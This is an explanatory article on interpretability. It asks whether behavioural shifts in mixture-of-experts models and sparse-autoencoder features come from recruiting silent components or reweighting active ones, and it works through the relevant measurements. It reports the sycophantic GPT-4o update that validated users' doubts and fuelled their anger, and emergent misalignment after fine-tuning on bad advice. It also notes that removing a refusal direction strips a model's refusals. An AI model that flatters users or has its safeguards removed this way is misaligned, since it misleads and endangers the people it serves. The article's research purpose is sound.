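# Discrete recruitment versus graded reweighting in how sparse models represent behavioral shifts

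## What does it mean to switch a component on, or to turn it up?

When a language model starts to behave differently, the change inside it can take more than one form. Parts of the network that were silent may become active, which is recruitment, or parts that were already active may come to count for more or less, which is reweighting. The distinction can be measured when a model, or a description of a model, is sparse, meaning that only a few of many available units are active at a time. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers fit to a finished model to rewrite its internal states as short lists of active features. Below, "component" refers to the units in either case, though the two kinds are quite different.

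Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, shows why it is hard to tell from outside a model whether a component has been switched on or turned up. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and fueling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the shift to several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

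That describes the training, but it leaves open at least two explanations of what changed inside the model. Perhaps GPT-4o already had machinery for flattery, learned from human writing, that stayed off in ordinary conversations until the update switched it on. Or perhaps machinery for going along with the user had always contributed to every reply, and the update turned it up. Either change could produce exactly the same transcripts.

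### Tokens, layers and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, attention moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each vector on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, describes the vector as a running total. After any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts have added so far.

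In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, many feed-forward networks, the experts, stand in place of the single block, and a small learned part called the router determines which of them process a given token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the standard procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix and adds a bias, which yields one score $s_i$ for each expert. It then selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores; call this set $S$. Only those experts run, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of what they produce:

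$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its gate weight. The gate weights of the selected experts sum to one. An expert outside $S$ contributes nothing, and its score has no effect on the output. Some implementations convert all the scores into probabilities before selecting, but the conversion preserves their order, so, as *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out, the same experts are selected.

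The proportion of experts active on each token varies a good deal between models. Yoon and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer on each token, and GPT-OSS-20B, which runs 4 of 32. The specifications in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* list 384 experts, with 6 active per token plus one shared expert. Shared experts process every token whatever the router's scores, so they are never off and cannot be recruited. According to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), they capture common features while the routed experts learn specialized ones. In the first few layers of DeepSeek V4, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation, a fixed table assigns experts to each entry in the vocabulary, so a change of context cannot change which experts process a given token.

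The same formula can produce both patterns. For example, suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the router selects two.

| Scores | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.0, **1.1**, 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| **2.2**, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the third score by 0.2 replaces the second expert with the third, whose gate weight goes from 0 to 0.29. Raising the first score by the same amount moves its gate weight only from 0.73 to 0.77. A rise of just 0.05 in the third score would not have changed the output. Recruitment in an MoE layer therefore happens when a smooth change in the scores crosses a cutoff and abruptly changes which experts are selected. This abruptness comes from the top-k rule and is not inherent to using experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) mentions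 a design called ReMoE with continuous routing, in which an expert's weight can grow gradually from zero.

A sudden change in gate weights may have little effect on behavior. In the second row of the table, expert 3, with a weight of 0.29, has replaced expert 2, which had a weight of 0.27. If the two experts compute nearly the same thing for this token, the swap changes little. Yoon and colleagues measured how much the choice of experts can matter by forcing the last MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B to use 32 alternative sets of experts at each token of math solutions known to be correct. Where the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability above 0.9, the best set improved on the router's choice by 0.2 percentage points. Where that average was 0.5 or lower, the improvement was 20.4 points.

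Training also treats recruitment and reweighting differently. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each number, and find that it is zero for the score of an unselected expert. The language-modeling objective therefore directly adjusts the gate weights only of experts that are already selected. An unselected expert can still be selected later if the scores of competing experts fall, if changes in earlier layers alter the vector that reaches the router, or if its own row of router weights shifts. That row can shift because of other tokens on which the expert does run, or because of the extra training terms that spread work evenly across experts. Recruitment need not be rare, but unlike reweighting, it has no direct training signal.

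### Features and the rules that make them active

Dense models have no experts to count, and their individual neurons make poor units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the vectors at some layer. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, it has two halves:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

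The encoder turns the model's activation vector $a$ into a much longer vector $f$, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns $f$ back into $\hat a$, an approximation of $a$. Each entry of $f$ multiplies one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space. A feature is that direction together with the value of its entry, called its activation, on each token. Training makes $\hat a$ close to $a$, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active features small. People then infer what a feature represents by reading the texts on which its activation is highest.

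A feature is usually considered active if its value is above zero, a convention that *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states explicitly. Which features end up above zero depends on the activation rule, $\sigma$. Suppose the encoder computes 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 for four features before the rule is applied.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so three features are active. TopK, with $k$ = 2, keeps the two largest values, so only the first two features are active. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and passes values above it unchanged. If the thresholds were 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, only the first and third features would be active. Later variants combine these ideas. For instance, BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a whole batch of tokens during training, so some tokens get more than others, and then uses a single fixed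 threshold after training.

Whether a feature is "on" depends partly on the SAE's activation function. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, it depends only on the feature's own pre-activation. Under TopK, features compete for places as experts do, so one can turn off because another's pre-activation has risen. A feature that turns on under ReLU may start from a tiny value, while under JumpReLU it starts at or above its threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows that swapping the activation function of a trained SAE can change the number of active features without any change to the language model.

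The rule also affects strength. Early SAEs achieved sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activation values. Barez and colleagues describe the side effect, called shrinkage, in which a feature can get a low value even when it is clearly present. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, which in effect builds the distinction between recruitment and reweighting into the encoder.

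An MoE model is sparse by construction, while an SAE is a sparse description fitted afterwards. I think this is the most important difference to remember when comparing their results.

An unselected expert does not run, but a feature that the SAE sets to zero may still be faintly present in the model, because the model's own vector is not sparse and can point partly along that feature's direction. If the feature was already present in this way and then seems to switch on, the SAE's description shows recruitment even though the change in the model was closer to reweighting.

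### Four changes that look alike from outside

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, observe that the same drop in an unwanted behavior could mean that training removed a mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the representation behind it, steered the model away from the states in which it is active, or weakened its influence on the output. For a single component, four cases need separating:

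1. Training creates a component that did not exist.
2. An existing component becomes active in a context where it was silent.
3. A component that was already active there contributes more, or less.
4. The component itself changes: a feature's direction rotates, or an expert's weights come to compute something else.

Creation and new use are both recruitment, the third case is reweighting, and the fourth is rewriting.

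Creation is the hardest to observe. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) does not add experts to an MoE model, and an SAE fitted before the training has no entry for a feature that arose during it. To find such a feature, researchers have to fit a new dictionary, or a joint one for both models, called a crosscoder. Some indirect evidence suggests that training does not create sycophancy as a wholly separate mechanism. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares 1,000 weights selected to suppress sycophancy with 1,000 selected to suppress the useful behavior of updating answers based on reliable sources. Roughly a third appear in both sets. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different random seeds gives an overlap of 70–85%, so the two mechanisms share parts but are far from identical.

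The usual example of new use comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fitted an SAE on GPT-4o's pre-training data and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, had a higher average activation on the test prompts after fine-tuning. The feature was already in the dictionary before fine-tuning, which is evidence against creation. But an average rises whether a feature becomes active on more tokens or stronger on the same ones, so distinguishing new use from reweighting requires measuring frequency and magnitude separately.

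Reweighting can also happen downstream of the component. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) took a feature of the base version of Gemma-2-9B that is associated with talking to someone, as opposed to continuing a text. They added its direction to the internal states of both the base model and the post-trained version, which had been trained further as an assistant. They then tested both models on accounts of personal conflicts in which human judges had found the writer at fault. Adding the direction raised the share of answers that excused the writer by 0.5 percentage points in the base model and 7.8 points in the post-trained one. Because the same addition had a larger effect after post-training, the later computation must have come to respond more to that direction. The feature's activation value would not show this change, and the experiment does not show how strongly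 either model activates the feature without the intervention.

Rewriting is easy to mistake for a change of strength. If a direction rotates by 60 degrees, its projection onto the old direction is half as long, and an SAE fitted earlier could show a weaker feature, or under JumpReLU no active feature at all, though the model may represent the concept as strongly as ever. Wang and colleagues handle this by modeling the probability of a behavior as

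$$p \approx \text{logistic}\big(\beta^{\top}[z + \tau]\big), \qquad z = U^{\top}\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the standardized internal state, $U$ is a small set of directions that supports the behavior, $z$ is the state's position along those directions, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ govern how the position affects the output. If $U$ moves, that is rewriting. If $U$ stays and either the typical $z$ or the readout changes, they call it reweighting. Their term is broader than the one in the list above, since a dormant mechanism that the model starts to enter would count as reweighted. For anyone watching a particular component, whether it was silent before is exactly what the broader term leaves out.

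### Changes from training and changes from the prompt

Training can produce any of the four cases. A prompt can produce only new use and reweighting, because it doesn't change the model's weights and so leaves its experts and the directions it can write unchanged. OpenAI changed both the prompt and the weights in response to the sycophantic update. Late on the Sunday after the release, the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to soften the behavior in the deployed model. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model.

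Shifts within a fixed model can also be gradual. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) tracks how sycophancy-related SAE features strengthen or weaken from one stage to the next as a model reasons toward an answer. The analysis scales each feature's trajectory separately, so it shows when a feature rises or falls but not whether one feature is stronger than another.

The two causes are easy to confuse. A model that has become more sycophantic writes different replies, and each token becomes context for the next, so components may switch on because of the flattering text the model has already written. To isolate the effect of training, one has to run the old and new models on identical text.

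## How can the two patterns be told apart in measurements?

Running the old and new models on identical text gives each component's value on every token before and after the change. An average of these values combines how often the component is active with how strongly it activates, so comparing averages is not enough, as the persona feature in GPT-4o showed. Separating frequency from strength takes only a little arithmetic, but interpreting the result is harder because the rule that decides what counts as active can make one pattern look like the other.

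### Frequency times magnitude

Let $p$ be a feature's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active, and let $m$ be its mean magnitude on those tokens. Since the feature is zero everywhere else, its mean activation over all tokens is

$$A = p\,m$$

A feature that is active on 2% of tokens with a mean value of 3 has a mean activation of 0.06, and so does one that is active on 3% of tokens with a mean value of 2. A change in $A$ splits exactly into two parts:

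$$\Delta A = \bar m\,\Delta p + \bar p\,\Delta m$$

The bars mark the average of the before and after values. Suppose $p$ rises from 2% to 3% and $m$ from 3 to 4, so that $A$ doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. Frequency then accounts for 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 of the rise and magnitude for 0.025 × 1 = 0.025. The extra tokens at the old strength contribute 0.03, and the extra strength on the old tokens contributes 0.02. The remaining 0.01 exists only because both rose, and the formula splits it equally by convention.

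For an expert, $p$ is the probability that the router selects it and $m$ is its mean gate weight when selected. If $p$ rises from 10% to 15% and $m$ rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the expert's average weight across all tokens rises from 0.020 to 0.036. Of that rise, 0.011 comes from more frequent selection and 0.005 from larger weights.

The split requires a study to record both quantities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) define a feature's drift during training as the change in its mean activation and track its firing rate separately, so $m$ can be calculated by dividing mean activation by firing rate. They also use a "strong-fire rate", the share of generated tokens on which the feature's value exceeds 0.5, which mixes how often a feature fires with how strongly. If a feature's value rose from 0.4 to 0.6 on exactly the same tokens, its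 strong-fire rate would rise from zero even though it fired no more often.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare a feature's activation on a prompt with its activation on altered versions of that prompt. They keep features whose changes are large and usually go in the same direction, for example in at least four of five versions. This guards against one-off noise. On new versions, the chosen features changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for a matched random selection. But the method treats an increase from 0 to 1 the same as an increase from 3 to 4, so it finds features that change without distinguishing recruitment from reweighting.

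Counting selected experts can overstate how many are active, because some routers can give a selected expert a weight of exactly zero. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) therefore counts expert load twice, once over all selections and once over those with positive weight. Gate weight is also an incomplete measure of an expert's strength, because it multiplies an output that may be large or small. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) examined "super experts", a handful of experts with rare but extreme outputs. Adding a learned prefix, a set of trained vectors that the model can attend to at every layer, sometimes shrank the largest output of such an expert by three orders of magnitude, a change that gate weights alone would not reveal.

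Gate weights are shares of a fixed total, but feature activations are not. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a comparable share for features, called dominance, as a feature's activation on an input divided by the sum of all feature activations on that input. Across the SAEs the paper evaluated, the ten most frequently firing features together made up a median of 7.8% of the total, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Using shares makes features and experts easier to compare, but a share can rise merely because everything else has fallen.

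### Comparing which components are active

Several common measures ignore strength altogether. To compare expert usage, Aleksandrov and colleagues use the total variation distance. If $u_e$ is the share of a layer's expert assignments that go to expert $e$ before the change, and $\tilde u_e$ the share after it, then

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_e |\tilde u_e - u_e|$$

If the shares of four experts go from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 30, 30, 30 and 10%, the distance is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the assignments would have to move to restore the original shares.

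This measure compares totals, so changes on individual tokens can cancel out. Suppose half the tokens use expert 1 and half use expert 2, and then the two halves swap. Every token goes through a different expert, but the distance is zero. *DuoMI* (2026), a method for transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, avoids this cancellation by comparing the two routing distributions for each token before averaging. If all selected experts have equal weight, the result is the average fraction of experts replaced.

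Usage profiles and token-by-token comparisons can give quite different impressions of the same model. Aleksandrov and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with versions that had learned vectors added to their context. On the text to be classified, the usage profiles differed by 0.11 to 0.17 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.05 to 0.08 in the last. The versions with 500 learned vectors replaced 21–22% of the eight experts selected for each token. At least one expert changed in 87–90% of cases, and the top-ranked expert changed in 37–40%.

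The usual measure of overlap between sets of active components is intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of components active both times divided by the number active at either time. Two sets of eight experts with six in common have a union of ten, so their overlap is 0.6 even though only two of the eight are new. If both sets have the same size and a fraction $r$ of the members is new, the overlap is $(1-r)/(1+r)$, which is lower than the fraction of members kept, $1-r$.

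The measured overlap also depends on which tokens are included. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the active features of base models and their chat versions on identical tokens and found overlaps of only 0.1 to 0.5. But they measured this on tokens where the two models' internal vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were about 13–17% of the total, depending on the layer. These are the tokens where the models differ most, so the overlap on ordinary tokens is presumably higher.

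Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, use a different measure to connect experts to a behavior. They label the segments of a model's reasoning as planning, reflection and so on, then calculate how much more often the router selects an expert during one behavior than in the dataset as a whole. For example, an expert that runs on 6% of all tokens and 15% of reflection tokens has a rise of 9 percentage points.

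This score compares tokens with the behavior to the whole dataset, which includes those tokens. If the behavior fills a share $q$ of the text, the score is therefore only $(1-q)$ times the gap between tokens with the behavior and tokens without it. The score is also a difference rather than a ratio, so it favors experts that are already active often. An expert whose frequency rises from 50% to 55% scores higher than one that rises from 1% to 4%, even though the second has become four times as frequent.

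Overlap scores also need a baseline. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng took the ten experts most associated with each behavior in each dataset and found a mean overlap of 0.51 between datasets. Two random sets of ten from 128 experts would share less than one expert on average. But when the researchers shuffled the behavior labels within each reasoning trace, the overlap was still 0.20. Some experts evidently recur for reasons unrelated to the behavior, so shuffled labels give a better baseline than random sets.

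Finally, counting replacements gives them all equal weight, though some hardly matter. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), a study of how reduced numerical precision alters routing in the model OLMoE-1B-7B, reports that sending a token to its ninth-best expert instead of its eighth-best does very little harm.

### How a graded shift can look like recruitment

When a threshold determines what counts as active, treating a rise in $p$ as recruitment and a rise in $m$ as reweighting can lead to serious errors.

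Suppose the score that an SAE's encoder computes for a feature follows a standard normal distribution across tokens, and the feature is active when its score exceeds 2. If every token's score then rises by 0.5, the change in the underlying score is entirely graded, with nothing switching on.

If $\mu$ is the mean score, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the frequency and the mean value above the threshold are

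$$p = 1 - \Phi(2-\mu), \qquad m = \mu + \frac{\varphi(2-\mu)}{1-\Phi(2-\mu)}$$

| | Mean score 0 | Mean score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Mean value when active | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Mean activation over all tokens | 0.054 | 0.163 |

This purely graded shift looks mostly like recruitment because the feature becomes active almost three times as often. Under JumpReLU, which passes on the full score above the threshold, the feature's magnitude when active rises by only 3%, and the split attributes 97% of the rise in mean activation to frequency. Under ReLU, the encoder's bias in effect subtracts the threshold, so the magnitude rises from 0.37 to 0.44 and frequency accounts for 86% of the rise in mean activation.

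The magnitude barely rises because the group of active tokens has changed. The tokens that were already active gained the full 0.5, which raised their average from 2.37 to 2.87. But for each of them there are now almost two newly active tokens, which used to score between 1.5 and 2 and now score between 2 and 2.5. These average 2.21, which pulls the overall mean down to 2.44.

If both measurements use the same text, an analyst can track individual tokens instead of comparing group averages. Tracking shows how much of the rise comes from newly active tokens and how much from tokens that were already active. Here, it lowers the share that looks like recruitment from 97% to 90% under JumpReLU and from 86% to 45% under ReLU, although the shift in the scores is the same in all four cases.

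The result also depends on how common the component is. If the mean score had gone from 4 to 4.5 with the threshold still at 2, the feature would have been active on 98% of tokens before and 99% after. Under JumpReLU, only 13% of the rise would come from the change in frequency. The half-point shift would look like reweighting here, but like recruitment in a rare component. Most SAE features are rare by design, so finding mainly changes in frequency doesn't show that anything in the model was silent beforehand.

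The best way to tell the two patterns apart is to look at the scores below the threshold. If the whole distribution has shifted upwards, the change is graded. If most scores have stayed the same while a separate group of tokens now scores highly, recruitment is a much better description. The same can be done for experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng use the router's scores for all 128 experts to try to identify the current behavior from the routing, and the actual selections to find out which experts took part. For an expert, though, crossing the cutoff actually changes the computation, as in the earlier four-expert example.

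It is unknown whether frequency and magnitude are tied together in this way inside language models. In SynthSAEBench, the set of artificial activations on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs, they are separate by construction. A feature fires if a normally distributed number exceeds a threshold chosen to give the desired probability. The generator then draws the magnitude from another normal distribution, with negative values set to zero, regardless of how far the first number exceeded the threshold.

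The standard version of the benchmark has 16,384 features. Their base firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, while their mean magnitudes range only from 4 to 5. A researcher can raise a feature's firing probability without changing its magnitude, or the reverse, and check whether an SAE captures the change correctly. The two are not fully independent, because 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a "child" feature can fire only when its "parent" does, and its magnitude scales with the parent's. The published comparisons mostly test which SAE designs best recover the true features, and none recovers them perfectly. Still, unlike a language model, the benchmark provides a known answer to compare the split with.

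### When the number of active components is fixed

A TopK SAE keeps $k$ features active on each input, so a feature can enter the active set only if another leaves. The firing frequencies across the dictionary therefore add up to $k$, and if some features fire more often, others must fire less often.

Suppose three features have scores of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and the third score rises to 0.7. Under TopK with $k$ = 2, the third feature replaces the second, so the overlap between the old and new active sets is one third. Under ReLU, all three features stay active, so the overlap is 1. The same change in one score therefore appears as a recruitment and a disappearance under TopK, but as a single reweighting under ReLU.

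False recruitment is also possible. If the second feature's score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the third feature replaces it in the active set with the same score as before, 0.3. Anyone who looks only at the active set will see a newly active feature, perhaps with a suggestive label, even though the change in the model did not affect that feature's score.

This affects how to read the overlaps that Galichin and colleagues report, since their SAEs keep 100 features per token. An overlap of 0.5 means that about 33 of the 100 features are new, and an overlap of 0.1 means that about 82 are. The same number must have left, so the exits are not separate evidence that training suppressed anything. A feature's entry doesn't show that training strengthened it, either; that requires checking whether the feature's own score rose. SAEs with a fixed threshold, including BatchTopK SAEs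 once they are trained, don't force one feature out when another enters.

A top-k router selects $k$ experts for each token, so the selection probabilities across a layer's experts add up to $k$. The gate weights also have a fixed total, so raising one expert's weight lowers the weight of at least one other. When an expert drops out of the selected set, that is a real change in the model's computation rather than an artifact of the description, but it may have happened because a competing expert's score rose, not because its own score fell.

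### Larger activations or a stale dictionary

The number of active features can rise across a whole dictionary because the model's activations have become more variable, so more of them cross a fixed threshold. It can also rise because the directions the model uses have moved, so the dictionary no longer matches the activations it is supposed to describe.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) provides a way to separate the two patterns. Gupte, Cai and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and trained a parallel series of models on the same amount of real text. They then took SAEs fitted to the original models and applied them, unadjusted, to every later generation. In Pythia, the difference from the real-text models grew steadily in both the number of active features and reconstruction error.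 In Gemma, it was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19.

Their analysis replaces the SAE with a simpler linear autoencoder that describes activations using a limited number of directions. The cost of staleness is

$$S = \mathcal{L}_{\text{old directions}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best current directions}} \ge 0$$

where both terms are reconstruction errors on the current activations. If variance grows equally in every direction, the best directions stay the same and $S$ is zero. The number of active components can nevertheless rise a great deal. Gupte and colleagues count a component as active when its value exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in either direction. For a mean of zero and a variance $v$, the probability of this is $2\Phi(-\tau/\sqrt{v})$. With a threshold of 2, doubling the variance from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 4.6% to 15.7%, though the dictionary is as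 good as ever.

This is another form of the threshold problem. Doubling the variance changes the distribution in the same way as multiplying every score by 1.41, which is a clear case of reweighting. Yet if only positive scores count, as in a JumpReLU SAE, the split would attribute 91% of the rise in mean activation to frequency.

To test for staleness in the real SAEs, Gupte and colleagues trained the original dictionaries further on each generation's activations. This removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models and much of the gap in the number of active features. They conclude that the old dictionaries had become mismatched, since uniform growth in variance would have left nothing for the linear version to correct. The recovery in reconstruction is better evidence for this than the change in active features, because further training can also adjust an SAE's biases and thresholds.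 That could bring the number of active features back down even if the directions had not moved.

Individual features can change meaning even when reconstruction stays good. In Pythia, after the SAE had adapted, classifiers that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the real-text models, while classifiers that used all the features did about as well. The information was still there, but spread over more features. This can happen because, in the linear analysis, two directions can rotate within the plane they span without any loss of reconstruction. After a 45-degree rotation, a concept that had its own direction is split between two, each with 71% of the original value. One component then seems to weaken and another to switch on, though the model may represent the concept exactly as before. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind, and each series of models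 comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### What is lost without magnitude

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested how much information magnitude adds once we know which features are active. They removed magnitudes from sparse codes by setting every positive activation to 1 after the TopK step. Most of their experiments use transcoders on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

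The binary codes reconstructed the activations less accurately than the ordinary codes did, and substituting them for the original computation increased the model's prediction error more. Magnitude therefore carries information that the on/off pattern does not, at least with the same number of active features. This loss matters less for recognizing concepts in text. After additional training, classifiers that used a few binary features beat those that used ordinary ones at three of the four layers tested, for example by 67.8 to 60.4 at layer 9.

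Part of the missing information seems to have reappeared in how often features fire. Binary transcoders had many more features that fired extremely often. The most frequent was active on over half of all tokens, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. These frequent features were hard to interpret. Binary features were easier to interpret on average, but in the smaller model this advantage disappeared once Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired, though it remained in a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. They suspect that training a binary transcoder moves information normally held in weak activations into features that are nearly always on. If so, frequency and magnitude can partly substitute for each other in storing information, and which one changes can depend on the sparse code.

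This outcome may be avoidable. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its binary code lacks the constantly active channels seen in an ordinary SAE. However, the method still computes a substitute for activation strength, called burstiness, and the paper attributes the improvement partly to it.

Another reason to keep the magnitudes is that a feature can mean different things at different strengths. Quirke and colleagues examined one ordinary transcoder feature that fires inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range. At lower values, it fires in various texts unrelated to code. The new activations in the threshold example are mostly weak. A feature's label comes from its strongest activations, so if a behavioral shift makes the feature fire more often but only weakly, the additional tokens may have little to do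 with the labeled concept.

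## Does fine-tuning create new features or put old ones to new use?

Following a feature through fine-tuning requires one dictionary that describes the model before and after. If a dictionary fitted to the original model still works on the fine-tuned one, the new behavior probably comes from old features in new combinations. If it stops working, training may have created features or rotated old ones, or the dictionary may have been incomplete from the start. For ordinary chat training, the evidence so far favors reuse of old features. But the usual tests are easier to pass than they look, and most studies that report new features haven't ruled out simpler explanations.

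### Applying base dictionaries to chat models

A base model is trained only to predict text, and its chat version is trained further to follow instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on both and swapped them. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they replaced the chat model's middle-layer vectors with the base SAE's reconstructions. The chat model then predicted text about as well as with its own SAE, although in Mistral the base SAE needed more active features. The swap failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly newlines and the marker that opens a text, whose vectors are unusually long. It also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights had moved unusually far from the base weights.

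Kissane and colleagues took this as a sign that the internal states of base and chat models are often very similar. They left for later work the question of why, despite this similarity, a chat model refuses requests when a base model does not.

Galichin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes where and how strongly they activate, which they call feature drift. They tested this on six pairs of base and chat models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features each at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth.

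Moving these SAEs from pre-training text to conversations raised the share of variance they left unexplained by about 5%. Moving them from the base model to the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2–3%. The total loss was 7–8%, or about 9% relative to SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. Most of the loss therefore came from changing the text rather than the model. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attributed to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data.

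Good reconstruction can be weak evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four base models from different families, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. They then froze the list of features and added more models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version was among the original four, reached 1.006 times the explained variance of an SAE trained for it alone. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, did about as well, at 1.010 times. A new decoder can give every feature a new direction, so a high score here doesn't show that the directions existed before fine-tuning. The feature drift study used a stricter test because it kept the base SAEs unchanged.

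### What the old features explain where the models differ

Similar internal states could explain the transfer without any drift. To test this, Galichin and colleagues turned to the 13–17% of tokens on which the two models' vectors differ most. For these tokens, they calculated an "explained ratio":

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\ \hat x_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\ x_{\text{base}})}$$

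Here MSE is the mean squared error, $x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{chat}}$ are the two models' vectors on the same token, and $\hat x_{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's vector. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's vector than the base model's vector is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the old features capture part of what changed.

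The low overlap between the two models' active features, 0.1 to 0.5, comes from these same tokens. These features were all already in the base dictionary, so one that is active only in the chat model looks like an existing component that fine-tuning recruited.

This argument does not rule out that the overlap was low because the base dictionary described the chat model badly, which would make the selected features almost arbitrary. Galichin and colleagues reject that explanation because the reconstruction loss was only 7–9%. But that loss is an average over all tokens in conversations, while the overlap was measured on the most divergent tokens in pre-training text. If the 2–3% loss from switching models is in percentage points and fell entirely on 15% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would be 13 to 20 points.

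The explained ratio focuses on the divergent tokens, but at 0.7 the remaining error is 70% as large as the squared difference between the models. Some of that error would occur with any SAE. Comparing it with the SAE's error on the base model's vectors for the same tokens would show how much is specific to the chat model.

### Refusal in Gemma-2-2B

Refusal is a good test case because base models largely lack it and earlier research had found a single direction in chat models that controls it. Galichin and colleagues computed this direction in Gemma-2-2B by subtracting the chat model's average vector on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base SAE's features by the same difference, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's, and took the top 64 each time.

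A weighted sum of the 64 features chosen in the chat model reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, against 0.34 for those chosen in the base model. Only 5 features were chosen in both models. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%.

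A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves 1 − 0.51² = 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The rest could lie in features ranked below 64th, in features that would need negative weights (which the fitting method did not allow), or in the part of the chat model's vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Only the last would suggest that the dictionary lacks something. The causal result shows that the recovered quarter matters a great deal for behavior, but it doesn't show that the rest is also made of old features.

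Part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.34 comes from how the comparison was set up. The target is the chat model's refusal direction, which favors features chosen from the chat model's activations. The chat model also received each instruction in its usual template, while the base model received the bare instruction followed by a line break. Some of the 59 features missing from the base model's list may therefore be missing because of the template rather than the fine-tuning.

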